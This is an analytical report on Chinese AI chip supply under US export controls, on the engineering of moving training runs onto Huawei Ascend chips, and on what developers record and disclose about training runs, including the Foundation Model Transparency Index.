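Epoch AI's global figures put a rough ceiling on Huawei's output. If the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 grow 2.6-fold in a year, the world gains about 26 million. Even if Nvidia made all of them, Huawei's output, at 4% of Nvidia's, would be about 1 million. Anthropic alone was using more than that at the end of 2025, and Huawei has to divide its output among all its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a forecast smaller than what Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months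 of 2026.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck in making Chinese AI chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could probably make enough processors. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend processors. Each processor also needs HBM, which Huawei can no longer freely buy abroad. Huawei has developed its own HBM with the Chinese memory maker CXMT, but it is unclear how quickly CXMT can raise production. Epoch AI expects China's expansion to be too small for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

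Manufacturing is slow as well. JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from raw wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for a similar chip at TSMC, and SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer. A Huawei customer therefore waits longer than an Nvidia customer even when the factory has room for the order. Huawei also competes for wafers and memory with Cambricon, which was aiming to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

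Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, acknowledged in September that domestic demand far exceeded supply and that memory and optical parts were also badly short, so Huawei could send only small test quantities abroad. *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*, by 田, reports his remarks and cites analysts who think China's own lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, are years from matching ASML's in volume production.

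Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, and it intends to roughly double performance with each generation through 2029. It also plans to link up to 100,000 chips in one cluster to compensate for the shortcomings of each chip, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. But larger clusters need more memory, which Huawei is short of.

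### What five developers are known to have

No large Chinese developer publishes a full chip count, so the evidence is a mixture of company statements, anonymous sources and arithmetic:

| Developer | Disclosed by the company | Reported or estimated by others |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s (2024) | Plans at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia |
| Z.ai | Spent $216 million on outside compute for research, July 2024–June 2025 | About 12,000 chips running all year, at $2 per chip-hour |
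| Alibaba | Plan to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI over three years (2025) | A share of the 400,000 H200 approvals; perhaps 10,000 received |
| ByteDance | No count | As for Alibaba, and among the first to receive H200s |
| Moonshot | Apparently no count and no compute bill | No reliable figure |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for one training run, so its fleet at the time was at least that large. The Inner Mongolia project that Bloomberg reported is a plan. Its 160,000 Ascends would equal about 80,000 H100s, counting each as half an H100. If DeepSeek could train on all of them at 30% of their 8-bit peak, it could do about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, about three-quarters of Grok 4's training total. But DeepSeek intends to use the site to run its models, and it still relies mostly on Nvidia chips to train them.

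The Z.ai estimate is its bill divided by the price per chip-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year. That gives about 8,000 chips at $3.00 and about 16,000 at $1.50, not counting any hardware that Z.ai owns. The 10,000 figure for Alibaba and ByteDance comes from one person, who was describing "several major Chinese internet companies" that Reuters did not name, and neither company commented. Both had already been buying chips for years, and those older chips probably outnumber the new H200s.

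### Planning around rules that may change

Uncertainty over H200 supply could have delayed a Chinese developer's next model by months. Suppose that in January 2026, when BIS published its new policy, a developer planned to train the model on 50,000 H200s. Almost none had arrived by July. The first ones reached the mainland in August, and by November the developer would have had 10,000 if it was one of the favoured companies. Then Nvidia stopped shipping. After ten months, the developer would have had to either run a fifth of the planned computation or wait for chips that might never arrive.

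Chinese companies have also lost time by expecting rules to loosen. They showed little interest in the weaker chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell because they hoped for better ones, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nvidia*. After that hope faded, they rushed to order more than 6 million RTX PRO 5500s, twice as many as one source said Nvidia could produce for the whole world in 2027. Some of those orders are probably inflated, since a buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has reason to ask for more than it needs.

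Chips that a company stockpiles before a deadline may sit unused for months while it finds power and space for them, and the 600,000 in Hong Kong, if the figure is right, are not being used for training. The US could also tighten approvals again. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 licences. The New York Times found that one approved buyer's listed address was an empty building. These reports make it easier for Kessler's critics to argue for stricter review.

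There is less direct evidence that developers have made their training runs smaller, because they seldom announce a run they decided against. DeepSeek came close to doing so in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2. It wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that DeepSeek planned to use more compute for pretraining next time. DeepSeek did not blame export controls, but it would need more chips for that plan.

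### Do the controls work?

Supporters argue that the controls limit the size of the next Chinese training run. Critics, notably Nvidia, reply that the controls push Chinese companies to build their own chips and use compute more efficiently, while American companies lose sales. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, said the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of China's AI data-centre market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Kessler made a related argument for the H200 policy in January, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

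Chinese chipmakers have gained ground at home, as the critics say. Morgan Stanley forecasts that they will have 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. But market share doesn't measure how much computing power is available. If Nvidia sells nothing in China, Huawei's share rises even if it makes no more chips than before. Huawei's 4% and Xu's shortages are more relevant to the next training run, and both point to too few chips. Beijing also caused part of the shift to Huawei by turning away H200s that the US had approved. It might have been less wary of American chips if the US had never cut them off, though nobody can test that.

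Critics of the controls have a better case on efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model that shook stock markets, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and guesses that OpenAI's comparable o1 took ten times as much.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI doubts that such savings can close the gap. Scarcity may push researchers toward methods that use less compute, but companies with more chips can copy those methods from published models and run more experiments to find their own. Epoch AI thinks that training on the outputs of stronger models could cut the compute needed by a developer with few chips several-fold, but does not expect this to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

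The measured gap is about that large for the smaller companies. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Export controls may account for little of this, because neither company had nearly as much money as Anthropic. ByteDance and Alibaba are a better test of the controls. Together with Tencent, they were ready to spend $35 billion on workstation cards, nearly twice Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026, but they could not get most of them. Supply limits those companies. The tripling of H200 prices also suggests a shortage, since buyers with good alternatives would not pay that much.

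The gap in the compute of the largest training runs has grown, though not dramatically, and Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute has changed little. This suggests that the controls have not been decisive so far. Chips rented abroad may partly explain why the gaps have not grown more. If so, the November rule will have more effect than the earlier ones did.

Chinese executives have mostly described chips as a limit. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, said more recently that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Both men would benefit from easier access to chips. Huawei's executives sound more confident, but their company sells chips. Xu's admission of shortages is more persuasive because it goes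 against his company's interests.

The controls, together with Beijing's own limits, probably reduce the size of the largest Chinese training runs and are likely to do so for at least the next two or three years. After that, their effect depends heavily on Chinese memory production, and also on whether developers can train on Huawei's chips, which DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to do in 2025.

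## Can training be moved to different chips?

A developer that loses its supply of one chip can keep training on another only if its training stack works there. Moving the stack is possible, but it takes a lot of engineering to get the new chips running at a reasonable speed. In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, announced a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that it said it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. A year earlier, DeepSeek had failed to move its training to Huawei chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

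### What ties the software to a chip

Researchers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, where one line of code can specify a very large multiplication. The framework runs each operation, or operator, using a kernel, a small program written for one kind of chip. Nvidia supplies kernels and tools for its GPUs under the name CUDA. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), Huawei's equivalent, CANN, includes a library of operators, a compiler and a communication library called HCCL, and a PyTorch add-on maps the framework's operators to CANN. In principle, a developer can therefore change the chip and keep most of the model code, but the code may run very slowly.

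*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. With the publicly available recipe, the engineers got 11.67% utilization. They raised this to 34.22% by changing how the work was divided among the chips and rewriting the slowest kernels. At these rates, a job that takes 90 days on the tuned system would take about 264 days on the untuned one.

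Communication between chips took 52% of the time in the training step that the team profiled. The largest single item in the computing time, at 17%, was the backward pass of DeepSeek's sparse attention, a method that limits attention to the most relevant parts of a long text. The kernel for that pass spent most of its run moving data, so the chip's arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of it. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept the chip's matrix units almost fully occupied. Huawei has had years to tune the operators that every model uses, whereas a method that one developer invented recently usually needs a new kernel on each chip.

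Memory is a harder limit because software can't add more. Each 910C processor had 64 gigabytes, compared with 80 on an H100. Less memory means splitting the model into more pieces, which adds communication. DualPipeV, DeepSeek's method for overlapping communication with computation, keeps two pieces of the model on every chip. The Shenzhen team was already using 52 to 55 gigabytes per chip without DualPipeV, so they had to choose a different method.

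Chips also differ in the number formats they can process. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, so a developer that trains in 8-bit on Nvidia's chips would have to switch back to 16-bit and lose the extra speed. 8-bit formats can also differ from one another in how they trade range against precision. DeepSeek trained its V3.1 model in a new 8-bit format that it said it had designed for Chinese chips that were about to come out.

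Some of the dependence on a particular chip is in the model's design. Z.ai's engineers wrote in *GLM-5* (2026) that DeepSeek had chosen the number of attention heads in V3 to suit Nvidia's H800, and that this number was wrong for other hardware. Z.ai used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which kept the computation for training the same and reduced the computation for generating text. A developer can't easily make such a change to a finished model, so it has to plan for the new chip before pretraining starts.

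### Rewriting and retesting

A developer that changes chips has to rewrite or replace its custom kernels, its communication settings and its plan for dividing the model, and then tune them together. It must also adapt the software that generates text during reinforcement learning. vLLM, a widely used program of this kind, has a separate version for Ascend that replaces large parts of the original and lacks some of its features.

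Retesting kernels may take longer than rewriting them, because a kernel can be fast, pass simple checks and still spoil a training run. Z.ai found an example in the operator that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens for sparse attention. The fast versions of this operator could return slightly different results for the same input. When Z.ai used them in reinforcement learning, the model's performance collapsed after a few steps. The team switched to PyTorch's slower standard version, which gave consistent results. A developer that moves to a new chip has to discover problems like this again.

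A careful team would first compare each operator's output on the two chips, then train small models on both and check that the errors fall at the same rate. It would then have to train at larger and larger sizes, since some faults appear only with thousands of chips or after weeks of running. These tests use compute on the new chips before they produce anything the developer can release.

New model designs cause problems on familiar chips too. When DeepSeek released V4, Nvidia's own program for running models did not work well with it, and SemiAnalysis had to fix some of the kernel code. AMD's software also worked poorly in the first days, but improved greatly within a month. Nvidia's advantage is mostly the number of people who find and fix such problems.

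AI may reduce the work of moving training to different chips. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent that repeatedly edits an Ascend kernel, checks that its results are still correct, measures its speed and keeps the changes that help. The team noted that writing kernels is harder for such agents on Ascend than on CUDA, partly because there is much less public Ascend code to learn from.

### DeepSeek's failed run in 2025

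After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips but kept running into technical problems and never completed a successful run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Ascend chips to run its models. R2's launch, due in May, was delayed, which gave competitors more time to get ahead.

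People in the industry told the Financial Times that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's and had worse software and connections between chips. Any of these problems could stop a large training run, and it isn't publicly known which of them ended DeepSeek's attempt.

DeepSeek could recover because it still had Nvidia chips and software that worked on them, so the failure delayed it by months. A developer that had already given up its old chips could have ended up with no new model. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said at the time that Huawei was probably having "growing pains" and that it was only a matter of time before it caught up.

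### Did Huawei chips train DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5?

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and news reports disagreed about how it had trained the model. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek wrote that it had verified one technique on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Ehangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026). The technique divides up a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many specialised parts.

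That is a much narrower statement than saying Huawei's chips trained the model. A forum user, nsoonhui, quoted the passage as reporting speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times for running the model and up to 1.96 times for tasks such as generating text in reinforcement learning. The user got the quotation from DeepSeek's chatbot and had not checked it, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Generating text is part of post-training, but pretraining on thousands of linked chips is much harder to move.

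News reports disagree about how much of V4's training DeepSeek did on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek had avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely by training on Ascend chips, and Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek had said it trained V4 on them. According to a Reuters report cited in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei said that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's. Quartz (2026) reported that nobody outside knew how the work was split. In *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, Chow and Chen reported that Huawei had described its support for V4 as support for running the model, and that leading Chinese models still depended on US chips for training.

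Huawei's statement is the most specific of these. Huawei had a strong incentive to claim as much as it could, but it claimed only part of Flash's training. If its chips had pretrained V4-Pro, it would very likely have said so. The most reasonable reading is that Huawei chips did some of the training for Flash, the smaller model, and Nvidia chips did most of the rest.

The same doubt applies to GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026. Many reports describe it as trained on Huawei hardware, but Z.ai's own account doesn't establish that. Z.ai wrote that it had adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's, "from the first day", but the chapter on this work is about running the finished model. It explains how engineers compressed the model to fit on one Huawei server, combined small kernels into larger ones and scheduled users' requests more efficiently. The description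 of the pretraining infrastructure covers software methods and doesn't name a chip supplier.

Z.ai seems to have used Nvidia chips for at least some of the work, because one of the unreliable operators it tested in reinforcement learning was written in CUDA, Nvidia's software for its GPUs. This doesn't show which chips it used for pretraining, which would have taken about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP given GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens. Z.ai may have used Huawei chips for pretraining, but its technical report is not evidence that it did.

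### LongCat-2.0

Meituan's claim is much clearer. In *LongCat-2.0*, the page published with the model's parameters, the company states that it did "the full training run" and large-scale deployment on "AI ASIC superpods", which are large groups of tightly linked chips designed specifically for AI. Pretraining covered more than 35 trillion tokens, and Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint to undo a bad stretch of training. Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese chips for over a month, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering account.

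Meituan released the parameters on 6 July, and Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX immediately confirmed that their chips could run the model, according to Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026). Outsiders can now test how good the model is, but they can't tell from the parameters which chips it was trained on, so the claim that it was trained on Chinese chips still relies on Meituan's word.

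Meituan hasn't named the chip. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* explains that many outsiders think it was Huawei's Ascend 910C, because Meituan acknowledged using Huawei's communication library, HCCL, and the memory and network speeds match. The analyst TP Huang thought it was Huawei's newer Atlas 950 system, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. The dates make the 910C more likely. Chow and Chen reported in April that the Ascend 950 chips were expected by the end of the year. Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 at the end of June, after an anonymous version had been in public use for two months, so the company could hardly have had 50,000 of the new chips early enough to train the model.

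The company's account matches the difficulties described above. Memory was the main bottleneck, since each chip had much less than an H800. Engineers moved data off the chips when memory ran short and recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them. They also insisted on deterministic operators, which return identical results every time, and wrote checks for accidental bit flips. According to Machine Heart's *Beyond DeepSeek V4*, the deterministic versions at first ran 20 to 70 times slower than the ordinary ones, and rewriting the attention operator cut the slowdown to about 5%. That article also gives an impossible cluster size of 5 to 6 million chips, so its slowdown figures may be wrong too.

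Meituan's engineers reportedly raised utilization by half, to more than 30%, and cut the daily failure rate by over 70%. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures. They are plausible given the Shenzhen team's 34% utilization on the 910C, although that team was post-training a finished model and Meituan was pretraining a new one.

*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes how Meituan trained an earlier model, with about 27 billion active parameters, on tens of thousands of "accelerators" that the report likewise does not identify. If those were also Chinese chips, the team had already done at least one large training run on them before LongCat-2.0.

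### The compute behind LongCat-2.0

The formula 6 × N × D gives the approximate size of the run:

6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Converting this to chip-hours requires a chip speed, which Meituan hasn't given. The table uses two speeds. The H100's 16-bit peak serves as a reference, and half of that, roughly the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950, serves as a stand-in for the speed of Meituan's chips.

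| Chip speed | Utilization | Chip-hours | Chip-days | Time on 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 30% | 9.4 million | 0.39 million | 8 days |
| Half an H100 | 30% | 19 million | 0.79 million | 16 days |
| Half an H100 | 15% | 38 million | 1.6 million | 31 days |

Meituan wrote on its model page in June that pretraining took "millions of accelerator-hours", but by September it had changed the unit to "accelerator-days". The later version must be closer. If 50,000 chips ran for 30 days, they used 1.5 million chip-days, or 36 million chip-hours. A few million chip-hours would have occupied those 50,000 chips for only a few days, and pretraining would have taken more than 9 million chip-hours even on H100s at 30% utilization.

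The corrected figure fits the reported cluster and duration better than it fits the reported utilization. A month on 50,000 half-speed chips implies about 16% utilization, half of what Meituan's engineers reportedly reached. The gap may arise because the chips are slower than half an H100, or because the month includes time lost to failures and to the period before the engineers had tuned the system. The formula also leaves out the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, which adds up in long documents, and Meituan trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of very long text. The estimate of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore probably somewhat low, but it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

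That makes LongCat-2.0's training run about a quarter the size of Llama 3.1 405B's and about 2% the size of Grok 4's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's run, with about 49 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, works out to almost the same size, 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. On Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. It did worse than several American models on general knowledge and reasoning.

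If Meituan's account is true, it has shown that a company can pretrain a competitive model on Chinese chips at around 10²⁵ FLOP. At 15% utilization, the same 50,000 chips would do about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, enough for a successor trained with nearly three times as much compute. But the frontier-sized run of 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP considered earlier would need about a million of these chips, which would take a large part of Huawei's yearly output even if the software worked perfectly at that scale.

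### Using several kinds of chip at once

Anthropic has done what DeepSeek was trying to do, and already trains Claude on Trainium and TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs. Its engineers will still have to prepare their software for the AMD chips it has ordered. When it ran short of capacity in 2026, Nvidia's GPUs were the quickest to add, but TPUs make up most of the capacity it has ordered for later years.

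Using several chip designs takes engineering time. Each new training method may need a separate kernel for each design, and engineers have to test it on all of them. Suppose supporting an extra chip takes 200 engineers at $1 million each a year. That $200 million is about 1% of the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute in nine months, so it would pay for itself if it made the rest of the fleet slightly cheaper or easier to obtain. The same team would have cost Z.ai almost as much as the $216 million it spent on outside research compute in a year. A smaller developer has to rely mostly on software from chipmakers and open-source programmers.

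Splitting the fleet also limits the size of the largest training run. Anthropic's Trainium campus in Indiana held about 39% of the computing capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and the company probably could not have used the other 61% in the same pretraining run.

In return, Anthropic is less exposed to any one supplier. If SpaceXAI took back its Nvidia GPUs, Anthropic could move work to chips on which it already trains. It would still have to find free capacity and wait behind other projects, but it would not have to start porting its software after losing the GPUs. The Shenzhen team's results suggest that a developer forced onto unfamiliar chips might get a third of the useful work from them until its engineers had tuned the software. Having alternatives should also help Anthropic bargain over prices, though outsiders can't measure by how much.

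All four kinds of chip depend heavily on TSMC, which limits this protection. If a war or an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories, Anthropic could keep using the chips it already had, but being able to run its software on all four kinds would not help it get more.

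## What do developers record and publish about a training run?

An engineer who moves training to a new chip, or starts the next model on the old ones, needs to know exactly what the last run did, and that knowledge is easy to lose. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes how a group at The School of AI in Bengaluru trained LightningLM, a 120-billion-parameter model, on a single server with eight GPUs. The group first trained a smaller version, and some of its planning files gave a batch size of 128 sequences per step. The run actually used 56, because 128 had run out of memory in a test. The logs show 458,752 tokens per step, which is 56 sequences of 8,192 tokens. An engineer with only the planning files would have started with a batch size that did not fit in memory.

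### What a complete record contains

A complete record holds everything a competent engineer would need to continue a run, or improve on it, without asking the people who did it:

| Part of the record | What to save |
|---|---|
| Data | Every source and its version, the filters, the share of each source, and the order in which the model saw the text |
| Code | The exact version of the training program, including late patches |
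| Settings | The model's shape, batch size, number format, random seeds, and learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) |
| Software versions | Framework, drivers, compilers and kernels |
| Hardware layout | The type and number of chips, and how the software divided the model and data among them |
| Logs | Error, speed and other measurements at each step |
| Failures and interventions | Each crash and its cause, and each setting that somebody changed by hand, with the time and the reason |
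| Checkpoints | The parameters, the optimizer's state and the position in the data |
| Evaluations | Test results at each stage, with the test code, including results from methods that failed |

The order of the data is one of the harder items to save, because ordinary data-loading software changes it when the number of chips changes. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoided this when they trained a small model at the company Gensyn. They defined one fixed stream of text that does not depend on the cluster. To resume the stream, their software saves the number of documents used from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the random-number generator, and any text left in the buffer.

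Software versions can change during a project. Shravan's group used two quite different sets of software, so a single list of versions for the whole project would have been wrong. Without a patch, training with the later set could crash on its first backward pass.

Staff also changed settings during the 120-billion-parameter run. At step 193 they tightened a limit on how unevenly the model could spread tokens among its specialised parts, or experts. At step 732 they halved the speed at which the software corrected imbalances, because it had been overcorrecting. The run logs include the second change, but the first is recorded only in the transcript of a working session. A later team that copied the original settings file would miss both changes.

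A saved checkpoint may be unusable. An error in saving corrupted the one from step 3,009, so the group resumed from step 2,909.

### Why the next model depends on the last one's records

Developers often build a new model from an older one, and they then use records of the older model's training to decide how to train the new one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA started Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, from the parameters of its predecessor, Nano 3, and trained it on a further trillion tokens. Too high a learning rate at the start can wreck what a model has already learned, so the engineers began at the lowest rate they had used for Nano 3, 10⁻⁵. They raised it over 200 billion tokens to 10⁻⁴, a tenth of Nano 3's peak rate, and lowered it again over the remaining 800 billion. They reused nearly all the other settings from Nano 3. A team that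 had Nano 3's parameters but not its settings would have needed experiments to find a safe learning rate.

According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, Meituan started training LongCat-Flash from a checkpoint half its size and chose the training settings by extrapolating from smaller models. Both steps need good records of runs that never became products.

Failed methods are worth recording too. Shravan's group tried periodically merging small trained updates into the model's main parameters. This worked in models with under a billion parameters but made training diverge at 120 billion. The group dropped the technique and never established why it failed. A successor who saw only the small-scale results would have good reason to try it again on a much more expensive run.

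Other failures are hard to notice. One version of the group's tool for enlarging a model copied the old parameters under names that the new model did not use. The file loaded without an error, but some of the new model's parameters were still random numbers. An engineer who doesn't know about this fault may train for days before noticing it, although checking for it takes only minutes.

Most of a developer's research compute goes to work other than final training runs, so these lessons are much of what that compute produces. A developer that lost the results would have to repeat many of the experiments.

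Staff carry some of the results in their heads. Shravan graded the evidence for each major claim on five levels, which also show how far a record depends on people:

- *Artifact-grade*: anyone can reproduce the claim from the released code and models.
- *Checkpoint-grade*: the evidence is in a released checkpoint.
- *Log-grade*: the evidence is in a saved log or file of measurements.
- *Transcript-grade*: only the transcript of a working session mentions it.
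- *Recollection-grade*: somebody remembers it.

Only one claim received the lowest grade. The group remembered that sudden changes in the mix of training data had threatened to destabilise the model and that blending the mixes had helped, but it had saved no measurements. If the people who remember this left, nobody would know why the blending was there, and someone might remove it to simplify the code.

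The same thing can happen at a much larger company, where one person may know why a kernel has an odd workaround and another may know which alerts to ignore. Frontier developers don't publish how much they lose when these people leave. Good logs would record the workaround but often not the judgment behind it, so a departing engineer can take useful knowledge to a rival without copying any files. Keeping some of the same staff from one run to the next probably protects a developer better than documents alone.

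### Published files, runnable code and internal logs

Shravan separated the reproducibility of LightningLM into three layers. The first is the published parameters, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and accompanying papers, which specify the model. The second is runnable code, which lets others repeat the procedure. The third is the internal logs, checkpoints and session records, which show how the group produced the released model.

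The layers can be inconsistent with each other. The settings file from the 9-billion-parameter run can't be used to train that model from scratch, because it resumes from an existing model. Shravan's group therefore wrote a new script that performs the missing step. The script makes the procedure repeatable, but readers have to rely on internal records to know whether the original operator did the same thing.

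The third layer also had gaps. The software had displayed the source of each batch of data on screen without saving it, so the team could not reconstruct the exact mix afterwards. This mattered because a fixed number in the code had unintentionally raised one protected group of data to about 57% of the training mix for a while. The team used screenshots to date another change.

LightningLM is a small project that measures quality only by training and held-out error, with no standard benchmarks. Its audit is still useful because it is unusually frank about what its authors failed to keep. A developer with thousands of chips probably has better logging, but it also has many more experiments, teams and rushed fixes to track.

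Developers usually publish only part of what they record about a training run, if anything. They release most notable models without training code, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI calls for.

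### What three kinds of developer disclose

In 2022 Meta published something close to the third layer when it released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, along with its engineers' daily logbook of the training run. The run used 992 A100 GPUs for about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. When the training error shot up, the engineers lowered the learning rate by hand and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Meta later gave figures on interruptions to Llama 3's training but did not publish a comparable logbook.

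The table compares a closed developer, an open-weight developer and two fully open projects:

| Developer and source | Compute | Hardware | Data | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude system cards | No figure | Not given | Broad categories | No run log |
| DeepSeek, V4 technical report | No total, but enough detail for an estimate | Not named for the main run | Token count, no full list of sources | Instability and the fixes |
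| Ai2, OLMo 3 | Chips, duration and estimated cost | 1,024 H100s for the 32-billion-parameter model | Full dataset and processing code | Training logs and intermediate checkpoints |
| Marin, 32-billion-parameter model | Public run logs | Google TPUs | Named datasets and code | A retrospective with mistakes and mid-run changes |

Anthropic's system cards are long and mostly cover capabilities and safety tests. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages and describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The contents page of the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists the sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all on page 10. Anthropic's share prospectus contains far more about its compute than the cards do, because investors need to know what the company owes. But the prospectus covers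 spending by the whole company and does not break out what any one model used.

DeepSeek's report on V4 is much more useful to an engineer. It gives the model's design and the number of training tokens, which is enough to estimate the size of the run. According to BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4 Took Twice as Long*, DeepSeek also described sudden jumps in the training error and two measures that reduced them, but said it did not know why the measures worked. The main omission is the hardware, which is why outsiders could not settle whether Huawei's chips had trained the model. Without the training data, other teams also can't tell whether the instability came from the text, the design or the machines.

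The open projects publish parts of all three layers. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, released the data, code and checkpoints from successive stages of OLMo 3. It estimated that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or 1.4 million chip-hours, from the start of training to evaluation. Marin, which began at Stanford, plans its experiments in public and posts the results whether or not they succeed. In a retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model, the team described jumps in training error that persisted until it changed the attention design partway through the run. The team also found that its shuffling method had not mixed the data well enough.

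Openly documented training runs have so far been much smaller than frontier runs. At 30% utilization, OLMo 3's 1.4 million chip-hours would amount to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/300 of Grok 4's total. Readers can learn a great deal about training from OLMo 3's logs, but not about the faults that appear only with 100,000 chips.

### The Transparency Index

The broadest comparison of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. The December 2025 edition was still the newest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) discussed it.

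In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, including data, compute and code, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it. The team asked 23 companies to report on their main model as of May 2025, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the team collected public information with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

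The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Scores were lowest on what goes into a model, where companies earned an average of 9.2 points out of 34. The percentages below are the share of points each company received on three topics within that group:

| Company | How it acquired data | Properties of the data | Compute |
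|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% |

DeepSeek scored 44% on compute, earning four of nine points for disclosing the length of the final run, the hardware, the compute provider and how it divided compute among its teams. The score is for the older R1 model, so it is consistent with DeepSeek not disclosing V4's hardware. IBM was the only company to release code that outsiders could use to both train and run its model.

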